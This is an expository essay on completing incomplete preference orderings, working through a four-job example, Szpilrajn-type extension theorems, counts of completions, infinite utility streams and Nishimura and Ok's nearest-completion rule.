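# Completing Partial Preference Orderings by Extrapolation or Aggregation

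## What an incomplete preference ordering is, and what it means to complete one

A preference ordering records which options a person or group considers at least as good as which others. Economics, decision theory and voting theory mostly assume that such an ordering is complete, meaning that for any two options it ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. Real preferences often have gaps. Someone may be sure of preferring a certain job to a slightly worse-paid version of it, but not rank that job against a quite different one, even as equal. An ordering with such gaps is incomplete, or partial, and it causes difficulty for any procedure that needs a full ranking, such as maximising a utility function or counting votes.

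One response is to leave the gaps and accept any option that no other option beats. Another is to complete the ordering by constructing a full ranking that agrees with the original wherever the original ranks options. Aggregation can fill the gaps by combining several rankings or utility functions that all fit the person's settled preferences, for example by averaging or voting. Extrapolation can fill them with what the person would prefer with fuller information or after longer reflection. Both methods add comparisons that the person never made, and someone has to be able to defend them.

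### Definitions

In *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, Nishimura and Ok (2023) treat a preference relation as a preorder, which is a relation ≿ ("at least as good as") that is reflexive and transitive. Reflexivity means that every option is at least as good as itself, and transitivity means that if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z. Strict preference, x ≻ y, holds when x ≿ y but not y ≿ x. Two options are level, x ~ y, when each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable when neither is. An ordering with at least one incomparable pair is incomplete. Nishimura and Ok associate transitivity with rationality and completeness with decisiveness. On that view, incompleteness is different from inconsistency, and a person with incomplete preferences need not be making a mistake.

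A completion of ≿ is a complete preorder ≿* that meets two conditions:

- if x ≿ y, then x ≿* y;
- if x ≻ y, then x ≻* y.

The second condition requires a completion to keep the person's strict preferences as well as the weak ones. Without it, an ordering that ranks all options equally would complete any original ordering, because it makes every option at least as good as every other, even though it erases every strict preference. A strict completion also leaves no ties between options that were incomparable in the original. *Time functions as utilities* (2009) recounts that every preorder extends to a complete one without any new ties. Completions therefore always exist, and the difficulty is usually that there are too many.

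### Four jobs

Suppose a person has four job offers. P is absorbing work with long hours. P-minus is the same job at a slightly lower salary. Q is duller but leaves the evenings free, and R is middling in both respects. The person has not decided how much interesting work matters compared with time at home, but their settled preferences rule out most ways of valuing the jobs. An admissible utility is a utility function that those preferences do not rule out. In this example, two admissible utilities are enough to describe the person's position, one that gives more weight to interesting work and one that gives more weight to time at home.

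| Job | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 |
| P-minus | 9 | 1 |
| Q | 3 | 8 |
| R | 4 | 4 |

The unanimity ordering ranks one option at least as high as another only when every admissible utility does. It ranks P above P-minus because P scores higher on both utilities, 10 to 9 and 2 to 1. It leaves the other five pairs unranked because the two utilities order them differently. For example, P scores higher than Q on the first utility, 10 to 3, but lower on the second, 2 to 8. R is incomparable with all three of the other jobs, even though it might look like a natural compromise.

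Many full rankings are completions of this ordering. One strict completion is Q, P, R, P-minus, from best to worst. Another completion puts P first, then Q and R tied, then P-minus, and is not strict because of the tie. The ranking Q, P-minus, P, R covers every option but is not a completion, because it reverses the one preference the person was sure of.

The example shows why incomparable options cannot be treated as equally good. Suppose P and Q were equally good. P is strictly better than P-minus, so by transitivity Q would be too. But Q and P-minus are incomparable, so P and Q are not equally good. Philosophers use this reasoning, known as the small-improvement argument, as a test. If a person has no preference between two options, and still has none after one of them is slightly improved, the person was not indifferent between them. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) applies the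 test to hard comparisons, such as between a career in accounting and one in skydiving.

The same reasoning limits how a completion can use ties. It may rank Q level with P, and so above P-minus, or level with P-minus, and so below P, but it cannot rank Q level with both. An instruction to "count the gaps as ties" is therefore not a neutral way of declining to choose, and nobody could follow it consistently for these four jobs.

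### Representing an ordering by a set of utilities

The table uses a general device. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, define a multi-representation of an ordering as a nonempty set U of real-valued functions such that

x ≿ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

One utility function may be enough to represent a complete preference ordering, but an incomplete one requires at least two. Its gaps are the pairs of options that two of the functions rank in opposite order.

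Most of the theory concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with given probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded expected utility theory, assumed completeness but, as McCarthy and colleagues note, called it "very dubious" as an idealisation. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, was the first to develop the theory systematically without it. He thought all the axioms misdescribe actual people, but he objected to completeness partly because it is hard to accept even as an ideal. Some choices involve highly hypothetical situations in which a person may feel unable to reach an honest decision, and others are too complex to judge by intuition. It is not obvious why a rational person must have a preference in such cases.

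Aumann's theory used a single function whose expected value is higher for one lottery than for another whenever the person strictly prefers the first. A higher expected value does not imply a preference, because the function also gives different values to lotteries that the person cannot compare. Ranking lotteries by expected value therefore produces an expected-utility completion of the ordering. Aumann (1964), a correction under the same title, reported that one of the original theorems was false in general but true where a finite number of linear functions define the ordering, as in the example of the four jobs.

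Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 how to represent an incomplete preference ordering with utilities without filling its gaps. Their theorem has two main conditions. The first is independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes their ranking. This is plausible for gambles, where only one of the outcomes comes about, but much less plausible for literal mixtures. McCarthy and colleagues observe that few people's tastes in coffee, milk and sugar would satisfy it. The second condition is closedness, which means roughly that a preference that holds all the way along two converging sequences of lotteries also holds between their limits. Given both conditions, and some technical assumptions about the outcomes, there is a set U of continuous utilities such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly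 when its expected utility is at least as high for every u in U. McCarthy and colleagues proved that a weaker continuity condition cannot replace closedness when there are infinitely many outcomes, but the weaker condition is enough when there are finitely many, as here.

Which completions are allowed depends on whether the original ordering covers lotteries or only sure outcomes. A fair coin toss between P and Q has expected scores of 6.5 and 5, both higher than R's scores of 4 and 4. The unanimity ordering therefore ranks the coin toss above R, even though R is incomparable with P and with Q. Any expected-utility completion must preserve that ranking, so it cannot put R first among the four jobs. A completion of the ordering over only the four sure jobs can put R first, as in R, P, Q, P-minus.

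Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, makes the same point by treating the admissible utilities as a cone, a set that still contains its functions when they are added together or multiplied by positive numbers. Aryal proves that for finitely many options, unanimity across the whole cone gives back exactly the original ordering. For the four sure jobs, the cone is very large because it contains every function that scores P at least as high as P-minus. Preferences over lotteries shrink it to the weighted sums of the two columns in the table, with no negative weights, plus any constant. Adding any of these sums as a third column would not change any verdict, and this is the sense in which *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) can describe the representing set as essentially unique.

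Ranking by a single function from the set does not always complete the ordering. McCarthy and colleagues distinguish functions that never reverse a preference from functions that also keep every strict preference strict, and a multi-representation may contain some that do only the former. If P-minus scored 10 and 1, unanimity would still rank P above it, but the first utility would score the two jobs equally, so ranking by that utility would not be a completion. With the scores as given, each column does yield a completion. The first ranks the jobs P, P-minus, R, Q, and the second ranks them Q, R, P, P-minus.

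### Where the gaps come from

The same table could describe several quite different situations, and it matters which one it is.

An ordering may be incomplete only because an observer doesn't know all of a person's preferences. Nishimura and Ok mention voting records, which can leave an analyst with an incomplete ordering even if the voter's own is complete. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, give an example with options scored on three criteria. An analyst knows only that the client prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0), and assumes that a criterion on which two options score the same makes no difference to how they compare. The analyst can then infer that the client prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), but can't infer anything about how (1, 1, 1) compares with (0, 2, 2). In a case like this, the two columns for the jobs would be two models of the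 client that the evidence has not yet excluded, and asking the client one more question might settle the comparison.

An ordering may also be incomplete because the person is undecided. Cailloux and Destercke count something as a preference only if it stays the same over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes in how the options are presented. By that standard, there is good experimental evidence of incompleteness. In one study they describe, subjects considered two programmes for a polluted beach, a complete clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. When the experimenters asked 104 subjects to choose between them, 48% took the complete clean-up. They asked another 170 to state a value that would make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% of those answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up. The two groups consisted of different people, so the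 study does not show that any individual's preference reversed. Still, it is hard to believe that both procedures measured the same settled preferences. If they did not, then completing someone's ordering by questionnaire gives a result that depends partly on which questionnaire is used. A more direct way to detect indecision, which Cailloux and Destercke credit to Danan and Ziegelmeyer, is to see whether a person would pay a small amount to postpone the decision.

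A third possibility is that no information is missing and the values conflict. Some methods of multi-criteria decision making leave options incomparable in such cases. Cailloux and Destercke illustrate this with a rule on which one option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of three criteria, unless it falls behind by 2 or more on any criterion, which acts as a veto. Suppose the options score (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0). The veto blocks (1, 1, 0), which wins on the first two criteria but falls behind by 2 on the third, and (0, 0, 2) wins on only one criterion. The two are therefore incomparable under the rule even though every score is known, so more data would not help.

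Finally, the ordering may belong to a group whose members disagree. Suppose the two columns are the utilities of two partners deciding where to live and work. The unanimity ordering is then the Pareto ordering, and it can have gaps even when each partner is completely certain. Piggins and Salles (2007) similarly distinguish indeterminacy in an individual's preference from indeterminacy in a social one. Unlike in the other cases, filling a gap here necessarily means favouring someone.

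These are all gaps in tastes. A person may also lack definite beliefs about how probable the outcomes are. *Objective and Subjective Expected Utility with Incomplete Preferences* models incomplete beliefs and incomplete tastes together, with each on its own as a special case. The job example leaves out beliefs by giving the scores directly.

### Three readings of a gap

Knowing the source of a gap does not always settle what the gap is. Suppose the person with the four offers knows everything relevant about the jobs, has thought about them for weeks and still cannot rank P against Q. There are at least three views of their situation, and each gives a different meaning to completing the ordering.

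One view is that there is a fact about which job is better for the job-seeker, or which they prefer, and that they do not know it. Completing the ordering then means discovering that fact, so a completion could respect every settled preference and still be wrong. The best argument for this view is that it needs nothing extra to explain the small-improvement test. Someone who cannot tell which of two suitcases is heavier will still be unable to tell after slipping a postcard into one. Similarly, a person who is very uncertain how P compares with Q should remain uncertain when P becomes P-minus. The view is also plainly correct for the analyst with incomplete voting records, at least when the voter has a full ranking. It is less convincing for the informed and reflective job-seeker, because it is unclear what the hidden fact would consist in once every feature of the jobs is known. In *Parity,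 Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang denies that the hard cases are cases of ignorance. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang objects that insisting one of the usual relations must hold, though we do not know which, begs the question against anyone who thinks there are others.

The second view is that "better" is vague, much as "bald" is. Broome defends this view in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, using the supervaluation account of vagueness. A vague term has many sharpenings, which are acceptable ways of making it precise, and a statement is definitely true if and only if it is true on every sharpening. In the jobs example, the sharpenings are the admissible utilities, and "definitely better" is the unanimity ordering. Each sharpening that keeps the strict preferences strict is then a completion, and no sharpening is more correct than the others. It is definitely true that one of P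 and Q is at least as good as the other, but there is no answer as to which.

Broome's main argument turns on a puzzle about successive choices, which the four jobs can restate. On Monday the person chooses Q over P, and the offer of P lapses. On Tuesday, before anything is signed, the same employer offers P-minus, and the person takes it in place of Q. Neither choice was of an option definitely worse than the alternative. Yet the person ends up with P-minus when they could have had P. If there is simply no ranking between Q and the other two jobs, each choice was permissible, and it is hard to say where the person went wrong. Vagueness supplies an answer. Any sharpening that ranks P above P-minus must rank P above Q or Q above P-minus. By the first utility, Monday's choice was the mistake (3 against 10), and by the second it was Tuesday's (1 against 8). So the person definitely made a mistake,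 although it is indefinite on which day. I

t is a persuasive argument for anyone who already thinks that the person must have gone wrong somewhere. Broome himself once held that they need not have, and someone who still holds that view has no puzzle to solve.

Broome also used to rely on what he calls the collapsing principle. It says that if X is definitely not better than Y, and it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. This would rule out options that definitely stand in none of the usual relations. But Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions. One involves a traveller who prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and who otherwise does not care about size. France is borderline large and Ireland is definitely not large, so the principle implies that France is definitely the better destination. But that could be true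 only if France were definitely large. Elson defends the vagueness view without the principle in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, so the view does not depend on it.

Chang's objection is more serious and bears directly on completion. If a man is borderline bald, we can stipulate that he counts as bald, and no question remains. But if the person stipulates that P counts as better than Q, the substantive question of how the two jobs compare still seems open. Chang calls this a resolutional remainder. If she is right, choosing a sharpening produces a ranking but does not settle how the options compare. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, adds that the existence of vagueness does not exclude other kinds of gap, and gives a formal model that allows both.

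On the third view, the usual relations definitely fail to hold. Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, attributes the standard version to the philosopher Joseph Raz, on which two things are incomparable when it is false that the first is better, false that it is worse and false that they are equally good. Chang agrees that all three are false in the hard cases but holds that the items are still comparable, because they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. Arguments for these views start from the small-improvement test, taken at face value. Chang grants that the test alone is consistent with vagueness, so defenders also need the resolutional remainder, or something like it, to rule vagueness out.

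Chang uses a chaining argument to get from "none of the three" to a fourth relation. She starts with a version of Q so poor that P is clearly better, and improves it in small steps until it becomes Q. If no small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then P and Q are comparable, and since none of the three usual relations holds, some other relation must. Elson (2014) replies in *Heaps and Chains* that this looks much like the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. If "comparable" is vague, the argument most plausibly fails for the same reason the paradox does. If it is precise, comparability ends at a sharp point, and the claim that no small step can matter assumes what Chang needs to prove. This is a strong reply to the argument for parity, but it does not affect Raz's position.

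Raz's and Chang's views have much the same implication for completing an ordering. A ranking that puts P above Q is false as a report of how the jobs already compared, but it can be defensible as a decision. In that case the person, or whoever acts for them, has added a comparison that did not exist before. Chang thinks a person can do this by committing to one of the options and so giving themselves a new reason to choose it.

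## Extension theorems and the number of possible completions

Anyone who fills a gap in a preference ordering, whether to report a fact or make a decision, needs to know that the new comparison won't contradict the old ones. Szpilrajn (1930), in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*, proved that every partial ordering without ties can be extended to a full ranking without ties. According to *Szpilrajn-type theorems in economics* (Andrikopoulos, 2009), Arrow later stated the version for orderings that may contain ties, and Hansson proved it.

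### How the proof works

The proof ranks one pair of options that the partial ordering leaves unranked, then shows that the remaining gaps can be filled too. *Theory Szpilrajn*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs, gives a computer-checked version for orderings with ties.

If an ordering ≿ leaves two options x and y unranked, we can extend it by adding the comparison x ≿ y. Transitivity then requires a to be at least as good as b whenever a ≿ x and y ≿ b, so we add all of these comparisons and no others.

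Every added comparison is strict, and none reverses an old strict preference. Suppose otherwise. Then there would be options a and b with a ≿ x and y ≿ b, where b is also at least as good as a in the enlarged ordering. If b ≿ a held in the original ordering, then y ≿ b ≿ a ≿ x, which contradicts the assumption that x and y were incomparable. If the comparison of b with a was itself added, then b ≿ x, so y ≿ b ≿ x, which gives the same contradiction.

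In the jobs example, suppose the person ranks Q above P. Since P is better than P-minus, Q must also rank above P-minus, so one decision fills two of the five gaps. Ranking P above Q fills only one gap, because it leaves Q and P-minus unranked.

Repeating this step eventually ranks every pair if there are finitely many options. If there are infinitely many, the process might never end, so the proof applies Zorn's lemma to the orderings that extend the original without new ties. In a chain of these orderings, one of any two extends the other. Combining all the comparisons in a chain gives another such ordering, because any violation of transitivity or reversed preference would involve only a few comparisons, and these would already appear together in one member of the chain. By Zorn's lemma, some extension therefore cannot be enlarged any further. This extension ranks every pair, since the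 first step of the proof would enlarge it if it left a pair unranked.

Zorn's lemma is equivalent to the axiom of choice, under which one can pick a member from every set in any family of nonempty sets, even without a rule for picking. According to nLab's *linear extension of a partial order*, a weaker choice principle is enough to prove that a completion exists for infinite sets. With either principle, the proof gives no method for finding one.

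Rozen's *Completions for Space of Preferences* describes a simple method for finite sets. The method takes any option that no remaining option beats, gives it the next place in the ranking, removes it from the set and repeats. Of the four jobs, only P-minus is ineligible for first place, because P beats it. Choosing Q, then P, then R gives the ranking Q, P, R, P-minus. Different choices give different rankings, and every strict completion of these four jobs comes from some series of choices. The result always respects the person's preferences, but those preferences don't determine which eligible option to choose. A program that always takes the first eligible option on its list will produce a valid completion that depends on how somebody happened to order the list.

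### Either direction is possible

The first step of the proof works equally well for x ≿ y and for y ≿ x. Dushnik and Miller drew out the consequence in *Partially Ordered Sets* (1941) for linear extensions, which are rankings without ties that contain the original ordering. For any unranked pair, one linear extension puts the first option above the second, and another puts the second above the first. If we collect two such extensions for every unranked pair, they share exactly the comparisons in the original ordering, because they all preserve those comparisons and disagree about every unranked pair. Andrikopoulos reports that Donaldson and Weymark proved the corresponding result for orderings with ties.

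A person's settled preferences therefore never support one way of filling a gap over the other. Suppose someone argues, from the preference for P over P-minus alone, that the job-seeker must rank P above Q. There is a completion that keeps this preference and ranks Q above P, so the argument needs a premise from outside the ordering, such as a fact about what the person would think after a month in each job or a principle for weighing interesting work against time at home.

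This freedom holds for one gap at a time. A person who ranks P-minus above Q must also rank P above Q. Andrikopoulos (2017), in *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories*, describes a lemma of Arrow's that if no two options in a set are ranked against each other, any ordering of that set can be part of a completion. The person may therefore put P, Q and R in any order, but not P, P-minus and Q, because P is already ranked above P-minus.

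Dushnik and Miller also defined the dimension of an ordering as the smallest number of rankings needed to recover it. The four-job ordering has dimension two, because the rankings given by the two utilities agree only in placing P above P-minus. Dushnik and Miller showed that orderings of every dimension exist, so no fixed number of points of view would be enough to represent everyone's incomplete preferences.

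### Answers that contain cycles

So far the starting preferences have been transitive, but people's answers to a questionnaire may not be. Kotaro Suzumura showed that such data have a completion exactly when no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons includes a strict preference. If a cycle includes a strict preference for x over y, its other comparisons lead from y back to x. Any transitive ranking that keeps those comparisons makes y at least as good as x, so it cannot also keep the strict preference, and no completion exists. If there is no such cycle, adding the comparisons that transitivity requires does not reverse any strict preference, and the extension theorem then guarantees a completion.

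Treating the gaps in the jobs example as ties violates this condition, because tying Q with both P and P-minus creates a cycle that includes the strict preference for P over P-minus. A person who gave those answers would have to withdraw at least one, and Suzumura's result does not determine which.

Cycles made up entirely of ties don't prevent a completion, but they rule some completions out. If the person says that P is level with Q and Q is level with R, and leaves P and R unranked, every completion has to tie P and R. A strict completion would have to separate them, so none exists. The Archive of Formal Proofs gives the stronger condition for this case, which is that any two options on a common cycle must already be ranked as level in the data.

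### How many completions there are

The four-job ordering has 31 completions, 12 of them strict. We can count the strict ones by which job comes first. If P does, the other three are unranked among themselves and can follow in six orders. If Q comes first, P must still precede P-minus, which leaves three orders, and the same holds for R. That gives 6 + 3 + 3 = 12. Rozen's general method likewise adds up the counts for the smaller sets left after removing each eligible option.

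If ties are allowed, four options can be ranked in 75 ways. P and P-minus are tied in 13 of these rankings, which no completion permits. The other 62 form pairs that differ only by swapping P and P-minus, and P is higher in one ranking of each pair. So there are 31 completions, 19 of which contain at least one tie.

P stands above Q in eight of the twelve strict completions. This is a reason to rank P higher only if every strict completion deserves equal weight. Some rules for selecting a single completion make that assumption, but the person's preferences do not imply it.

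The number of possible completions grows quickly when few preferences are settled. Ten options with a single strict preference among them have 1,814,400 strict completions. But a modest amount of information can reduce the number sharply. In one of Rozen's examples with six options, nine of the 720 possible strict rankings are consistent with the original preferences.

Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting linear extensions is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions, where a computer can quickly check any proposed solution. A #P-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and most computer scientists doubt that such problems have a fast general method. Special cases can still be easy. Rozen gives a formula for orderings shaped like a family tree, and another for orderings that, like the jobs ordering, split into separate groups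 with no comparisons between them.

The removal method finds one completion in a short series of steps, but computing an exact statistic over all completions may be infeasible for a large set of options. A method that relies on such statistics will often have to estimate them.

### Completions that must be continuous

Most users of a completion want more than consistency with the original preferences. They often require continuity, which means roughly that a very small change in an option does not make its rank jump. More exactly, for any option x, the set of options at least as good as x and the set of options no better than x both contain their own limits. Continuity is useful because, as Andrikopoulos notes, a continuous ranking of a compact set of options always has a best option. That option is also undominated in the original ordering.

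Every completion of the four-job ordering is continuous because there are only finitely many options. With infinitely many, there may be no continuous completion. The simplest failures occur when the original preferences are already discontinuous. Suppose someone prefers a job with any amount of outdoor work, however small, to job B, but prefers B to an otherwise identical job with none. In a series of these jobs whose outdoor work shrinks towards zero, every job ranks above B, so a continuous ranking would have to place their limit, the job with no outdoor work, at least as high as B. The person strictly prefers B to that job, so any completion that keeps these preferences is discontinuous.

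Other failures are harder to foresee. A well-known one concerns infinite utility streams, which are endless lists of utilities between 0 and 1, one for each generation. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers 2014) sets out two conditions that many people find attractive. The Pareto condition requires that a stream is better than another if it gives some generation more and no generation less. Finite anonymity, a minimal form of impartiality, requires that swapping the utilities of finitely many generations makes no difference. Together they yield a partial ordering called the Suppes–Sen grading principle, on which one stream is at least as good as another if some finite reshuffling of the first gives every generation at least as much as the second does. In 1965, Peter Diamond published a proof, which he credited to Menahem Yaari, that no complete ordering can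 satisfy both conditions and also be continuous when the distance between two streams is the largest gap between them for any generation.

An example shows the conflict. Let stream x give the first generation 0, and divide later generations into blocks, where block m has m generations with utilities 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. Let y be the same except that the first generation gets 1, which makes y strictly better than x. Now reshuffle x by giving the first generation the 1 from block m and moving everyone in that block down one step, so that the lowest gets the 0. By anonymity, the reshuffled stream is exactly as good as x. But it differs from y only in block m, where each generation has 1/m less. As m grows, the reshuffled streams get arbitrarily close to y, so a continuous ranking would have to make x at least as good as y. The Suppes–Sen ordering therefore has no completion that is continuous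 in this sense.

A general theory of when continuous completions exist is hard to develop. Andrikopoulos points out that the problem is equivalent to a broad version of the question of when preferences have a continuous utility function, and lists work by Jaffray and by Herden and Pallack that gives conditions for particular kinds of continuity.

### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

If we drop continuity, a complete ordering of infinite utility streams can satisfy both Pareto and finite anonymity, as Svensson proved in 1980. Zame's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007) sketches the argument, which uses Szpilrajn's theorem to extend a partial ordering of the Suppes–Sen kind to a complete one. The extension keeps the strict preferences that come from Pareto and the ties that come from anonymity, so it satisfies both conditions.

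But the set of streams is infinite, so the proof depends on an axiom of choice and does not identify any particular ordering. Zame proved that this is unavoidable. Suppose two streams are drawn at random, with each generation's utility independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the ordering is measurable, meaning that there is a definite probability that the first stream beats the second. Reshuffling finitely many generations never changes whether the first stream beats the second, so by a theorem of Hewitt and Savage this probability is 0 or 1. It cannot be 1, because the second stream is just as likely to beat the first. So it is 0, and almost all pairs must be tied.

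It follows that some stream z is tied with almost every other. Take a set of streams with probability greater than one half, in which every generation's utility could be a little higher. Raise every generation's utility by a small amount, chosen so that the set of raised streams has the same probability as the original set. Almost all of the raised streams are strictly better than z, and together they have probability greater than one half. This contradicts z being tied with almost every stream, so the ordering cannot be measurable.

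Robert Solovay had constructed a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable, so Svensson's ordering does not exist in it. The model uses the standard axioms, but with dependent choice in place of the full axiom of choice. Dependent choice allows an infinite sequence of choices, each depending on the last, and Zame observes that it covers almost everything in formal economics and classical analysis. Zame also showed that, even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can define an ordering in the language of set theory and prove that it is complete and satisfies both conditions.

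Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, which applies even when each generation's utility is either 0 or 1. An infinite set of dates divides the future into consecutive periods. The first of two streams gives utility 1 to the generations in the odd-numbered periods, and the second gives it to those in the even-numbered periods. Lauwers showed that, for any such set, deleting some of the dates can change whether a complete, Paretian and anonymous ordering ranks the second stream strictly above the first. The sets of dates for which the ordering ranks the second stream strictly higher form a non-Ramsey set, and the existence of such a set cannot be proved from the standard axioms of set theory with dependent choice alone.

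Zame had also mistakenly claimed that almost all pairs of streams must be tied in any such ordering, measurable or not. Greinecker and Nielsen's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, a correction with the same title as Zame's paper, uses the strict form of Szpilrajn's theorem to obtain an ordering that ranks almost every pair strictly. Zame's other results survive. Even if such an ordering has almost no ties, a user cannot find out how it ranks the streams.

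Some constructions look more explicit than they are. Lauwers describes one that compares the total utility of two streams up to generation n, for every n, and uses an ultrafilter to turn these comparisons into an overall ranking. An ultrafilter labels each set of numbers as large or small so that whenever the numbers are split into finitely many groups, exactly one group is large. The construction needs a free ultrafilter, meaning one that labels every finite set as small. For example, suppose one stream repeats 1, 0, 0, 1 forever and another repeats 0, 1, 1, 0. Their running totals are as follows.

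| Generations counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for 1, 0, 0, 1, … | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Total for 0, 1, 1, 0, … | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The first stream leads at 1, 5, 9 and so on, the second leads at 3, 7, 11 and so on, and they are level at every even number. Which stream is better, or whether they tie, depends on which of these three sets belongs to the ultrafilter. Nobody can specify a free ultrafilter completely, so the formula still depends on an undefined choice, though a less visible one.

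Lauwers concludes in the 2014 survey that only constructible criteria can be used in policy debates, and that anyone who wants one must therefore give up completeness or weaken one of the other two conditions. This seems right for a policymaker who needs a public rule covering all possible streams, since nobody could apply Svensson's ordering or check whether someone else had applied it.

Each concession has a drawback. The Suppes–Sen ordering is explicit but leaves many pairs unranked. Ranking streams by the lowest level their utilities reach or approach is complete and impartial, but it ties 1, 1/2, 1/3, … with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, although every generation does better in the first. Discounting future utility is complete and respects Pareto, but it favours earlier generations, and small changes in the discount rate matter a great deal over long periods. Lauwers, citing Fleurbaey and Zuber,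 reports that a dollar invested now to benefit people 200 years ahead must return at least $16.13 at a discount rate of 1.4% and $206.11 at 2.7%.

Someone choosing from a short list of policies has an easier task. Without using the axiom of choice, they can apply the Suppes–Sen ordering to the streams on the list, group any that are tied, and complete the ordering with the finite removal method. They would have to defend how they filled each gap, and if they ranked another list in the same way, the method would not ensure that the two rankings agreed on the policies the lists shared.

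## Completions computed from the ordering alone

The person's partial ordering of the four jobs has 31 completions. One computed only from their settled preferences might seem less arbitrary than the rest. Computing it would not require deciding how much an evening at home is worth, or guessing what the person would think after a month in each job. Economists and mathematicians have proposed several rules for computing such a completion.

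### Tying the undominated options

The simplest rule produces what Nishimura and Ok call the canonical completion. It ties for first place all the options that no other option beats. It then removes those, ties for second place all the options that no remaining option beats, and repeats until none are left. Unlike the removal method, it takes all the unbeaten options at once, so nobody has to choose between them. For the four jobs, it ties P, Q and R for first place and puts P-minus last.

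This ranking turns three gaps into ties. It also places Q and R above P-minus, although the person never ranked them that way. Suppose P and R are no longer available, leaving only Q and P-minus. Someone following the ranking would choose Q, and their only reason would be that P, now unavailable, was better than P-minus.

The procedure can also run from the bottom up, as Montes, Pérez-Fernández and De Baets (2024) point out in *A correspondence between methods for ranking elements of a poset*. This version takes all the options that beat nothing, ties them for last place, removes them and repeats with the rest. For the four jobs, it puts P first and ties Q, R and P-minus below it. Both versions use only the person's ordering, but they disagree about whether P is better than Q.

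### The nearest complete ordering

One reason to start from the top is that people choose from the top. Nishimura and Ok make this precise by looking for the complete ordering whose implications for choice are closest to those of the incomplete one. They consider every menu, meaning every nonempty set of options that a person might have to choose from. On each menu S, an option is choosable if nothing else on the menu beats it. If M(S, ≿) is the set of choosable options under one ordering and M(S, ≿′) the set under another, the top-difference distance between the orderings is

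D(≿, ≿′) is the sum, over all menus S, of the number of options that belong to exactly one of M(S, ≿) and M(S, ≿′).

The canonical completion of the person's ordering of the four jobs is at distance 3 from the original. The two orderings differ on three menus: P-minus with Q, P-minus with R, and P-minus with both. On each menu, the person may choose P-minus under the original ordering but not under the completion.

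An older measure, introduced by Kemeny and Snell and extended by Bogart, counts the pairwise comparisons on which two orderings differ. Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, object that it ignores where the differences occur. In a strict ranking of five options, swapping the top two changes what a person would choose from eight menus, while swapping the bottom two changes the choice only from the menu that contains just those two. The Kemeny–Snell distance is 2 in both cases, but the top-difference distance is 16 in the first and 2 in the second.

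Nishimura and Ok's main theorem is that every nearest complete ordering is a maximal completion, a completion that could not contain more ties without losing a strict preference. This is not obvious, because the search covers all complete orderings, including those that reverse some of the person's preferences. In part of the proof, they suppose that a nearest ordering puts y level with or above x although the person prefers x, and pick the lowest such y. They show that moving y to just below x reduces the total distance, so the ordering was not nearest.

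They also give a quicker way to find the nearest completions. In a complete ordering, an option's score is 2^k, where k is the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. The ordering's index is the sum of these scores, and the nearest completions are those with the highest index. This works because a completion never adds a choosable option to any menu, so its distance is the number of choosable options it loses across all menus. An option remains choosable on the 2^(k−1) menus that contain it and nothing better, so half the index is the number of choosable options that the completion keeps.

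In a maximal completion of the jobs ordering, Q and R must each be level with either P or P-minus. That leaves four candidates.

| Maximal completion | Index | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R tied, then P-minus | 16 + 16 + 16 + 2 = 50 | 3 |
| P and Q tied, then R and P-minus tied | 16 + 16 + 4 + 4 = 40 | 8 |
| P and R tied, then Q and P-minus tied | 16 + 16 + 4 + 4 = 40 | 8 |
| P, then Q, R and P-minus tied | 16 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 40 | 8 |

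The canonical completion is the nearest here, but it isn't always, and there may be more than one nearest completion. In one of Nishimura and Ok's examples, a is better than b, b is better than c, and x is incomparable with all three. Of the seven completions, the one that ties x with a is at distance 3, the one that ties x with b is at 5, the one that ties x with c is at 6, and the four strict ones are each at 7. In another example, a is better than both b and c, which are incomparable with each other, and x is incomparable with everything. Two completions are nearest, both at distance 4. One ties x with a at the top and the other ties x with b and c at the bottom, so the rule doesn't settle whether x belongs at the top or the bottom.

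Which completion is nearest also depends on the choice of distance. Nishimura and Ok show that every strict completion is a nearest one under the Kemeny–Snell measure. For the four jobs, each of the twelve strict completions adds five comparisons, one for each gap, while the canonical completion adds eight because each tie counts as two. Under the top-difference distance, by contrast, all twelve strict completions are at distance 13, further away than any completion with a tie.

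Nishimura and Ok conclude that the Kemeny–Snell measure is too coarse for this purpose, and it can't select a single completion. But their measure favours ties because it doesn't distinguish them from unranked pairs. An ordering that leaves every pair unranked is at distance zero from one that ranks all options equally, because both allow any option to be chosen from any menu. Anyone persuaded by the small-improvement argument will think that turning an unranked pair into a tie adds to the ordering, and will want a measure that counts this addition.

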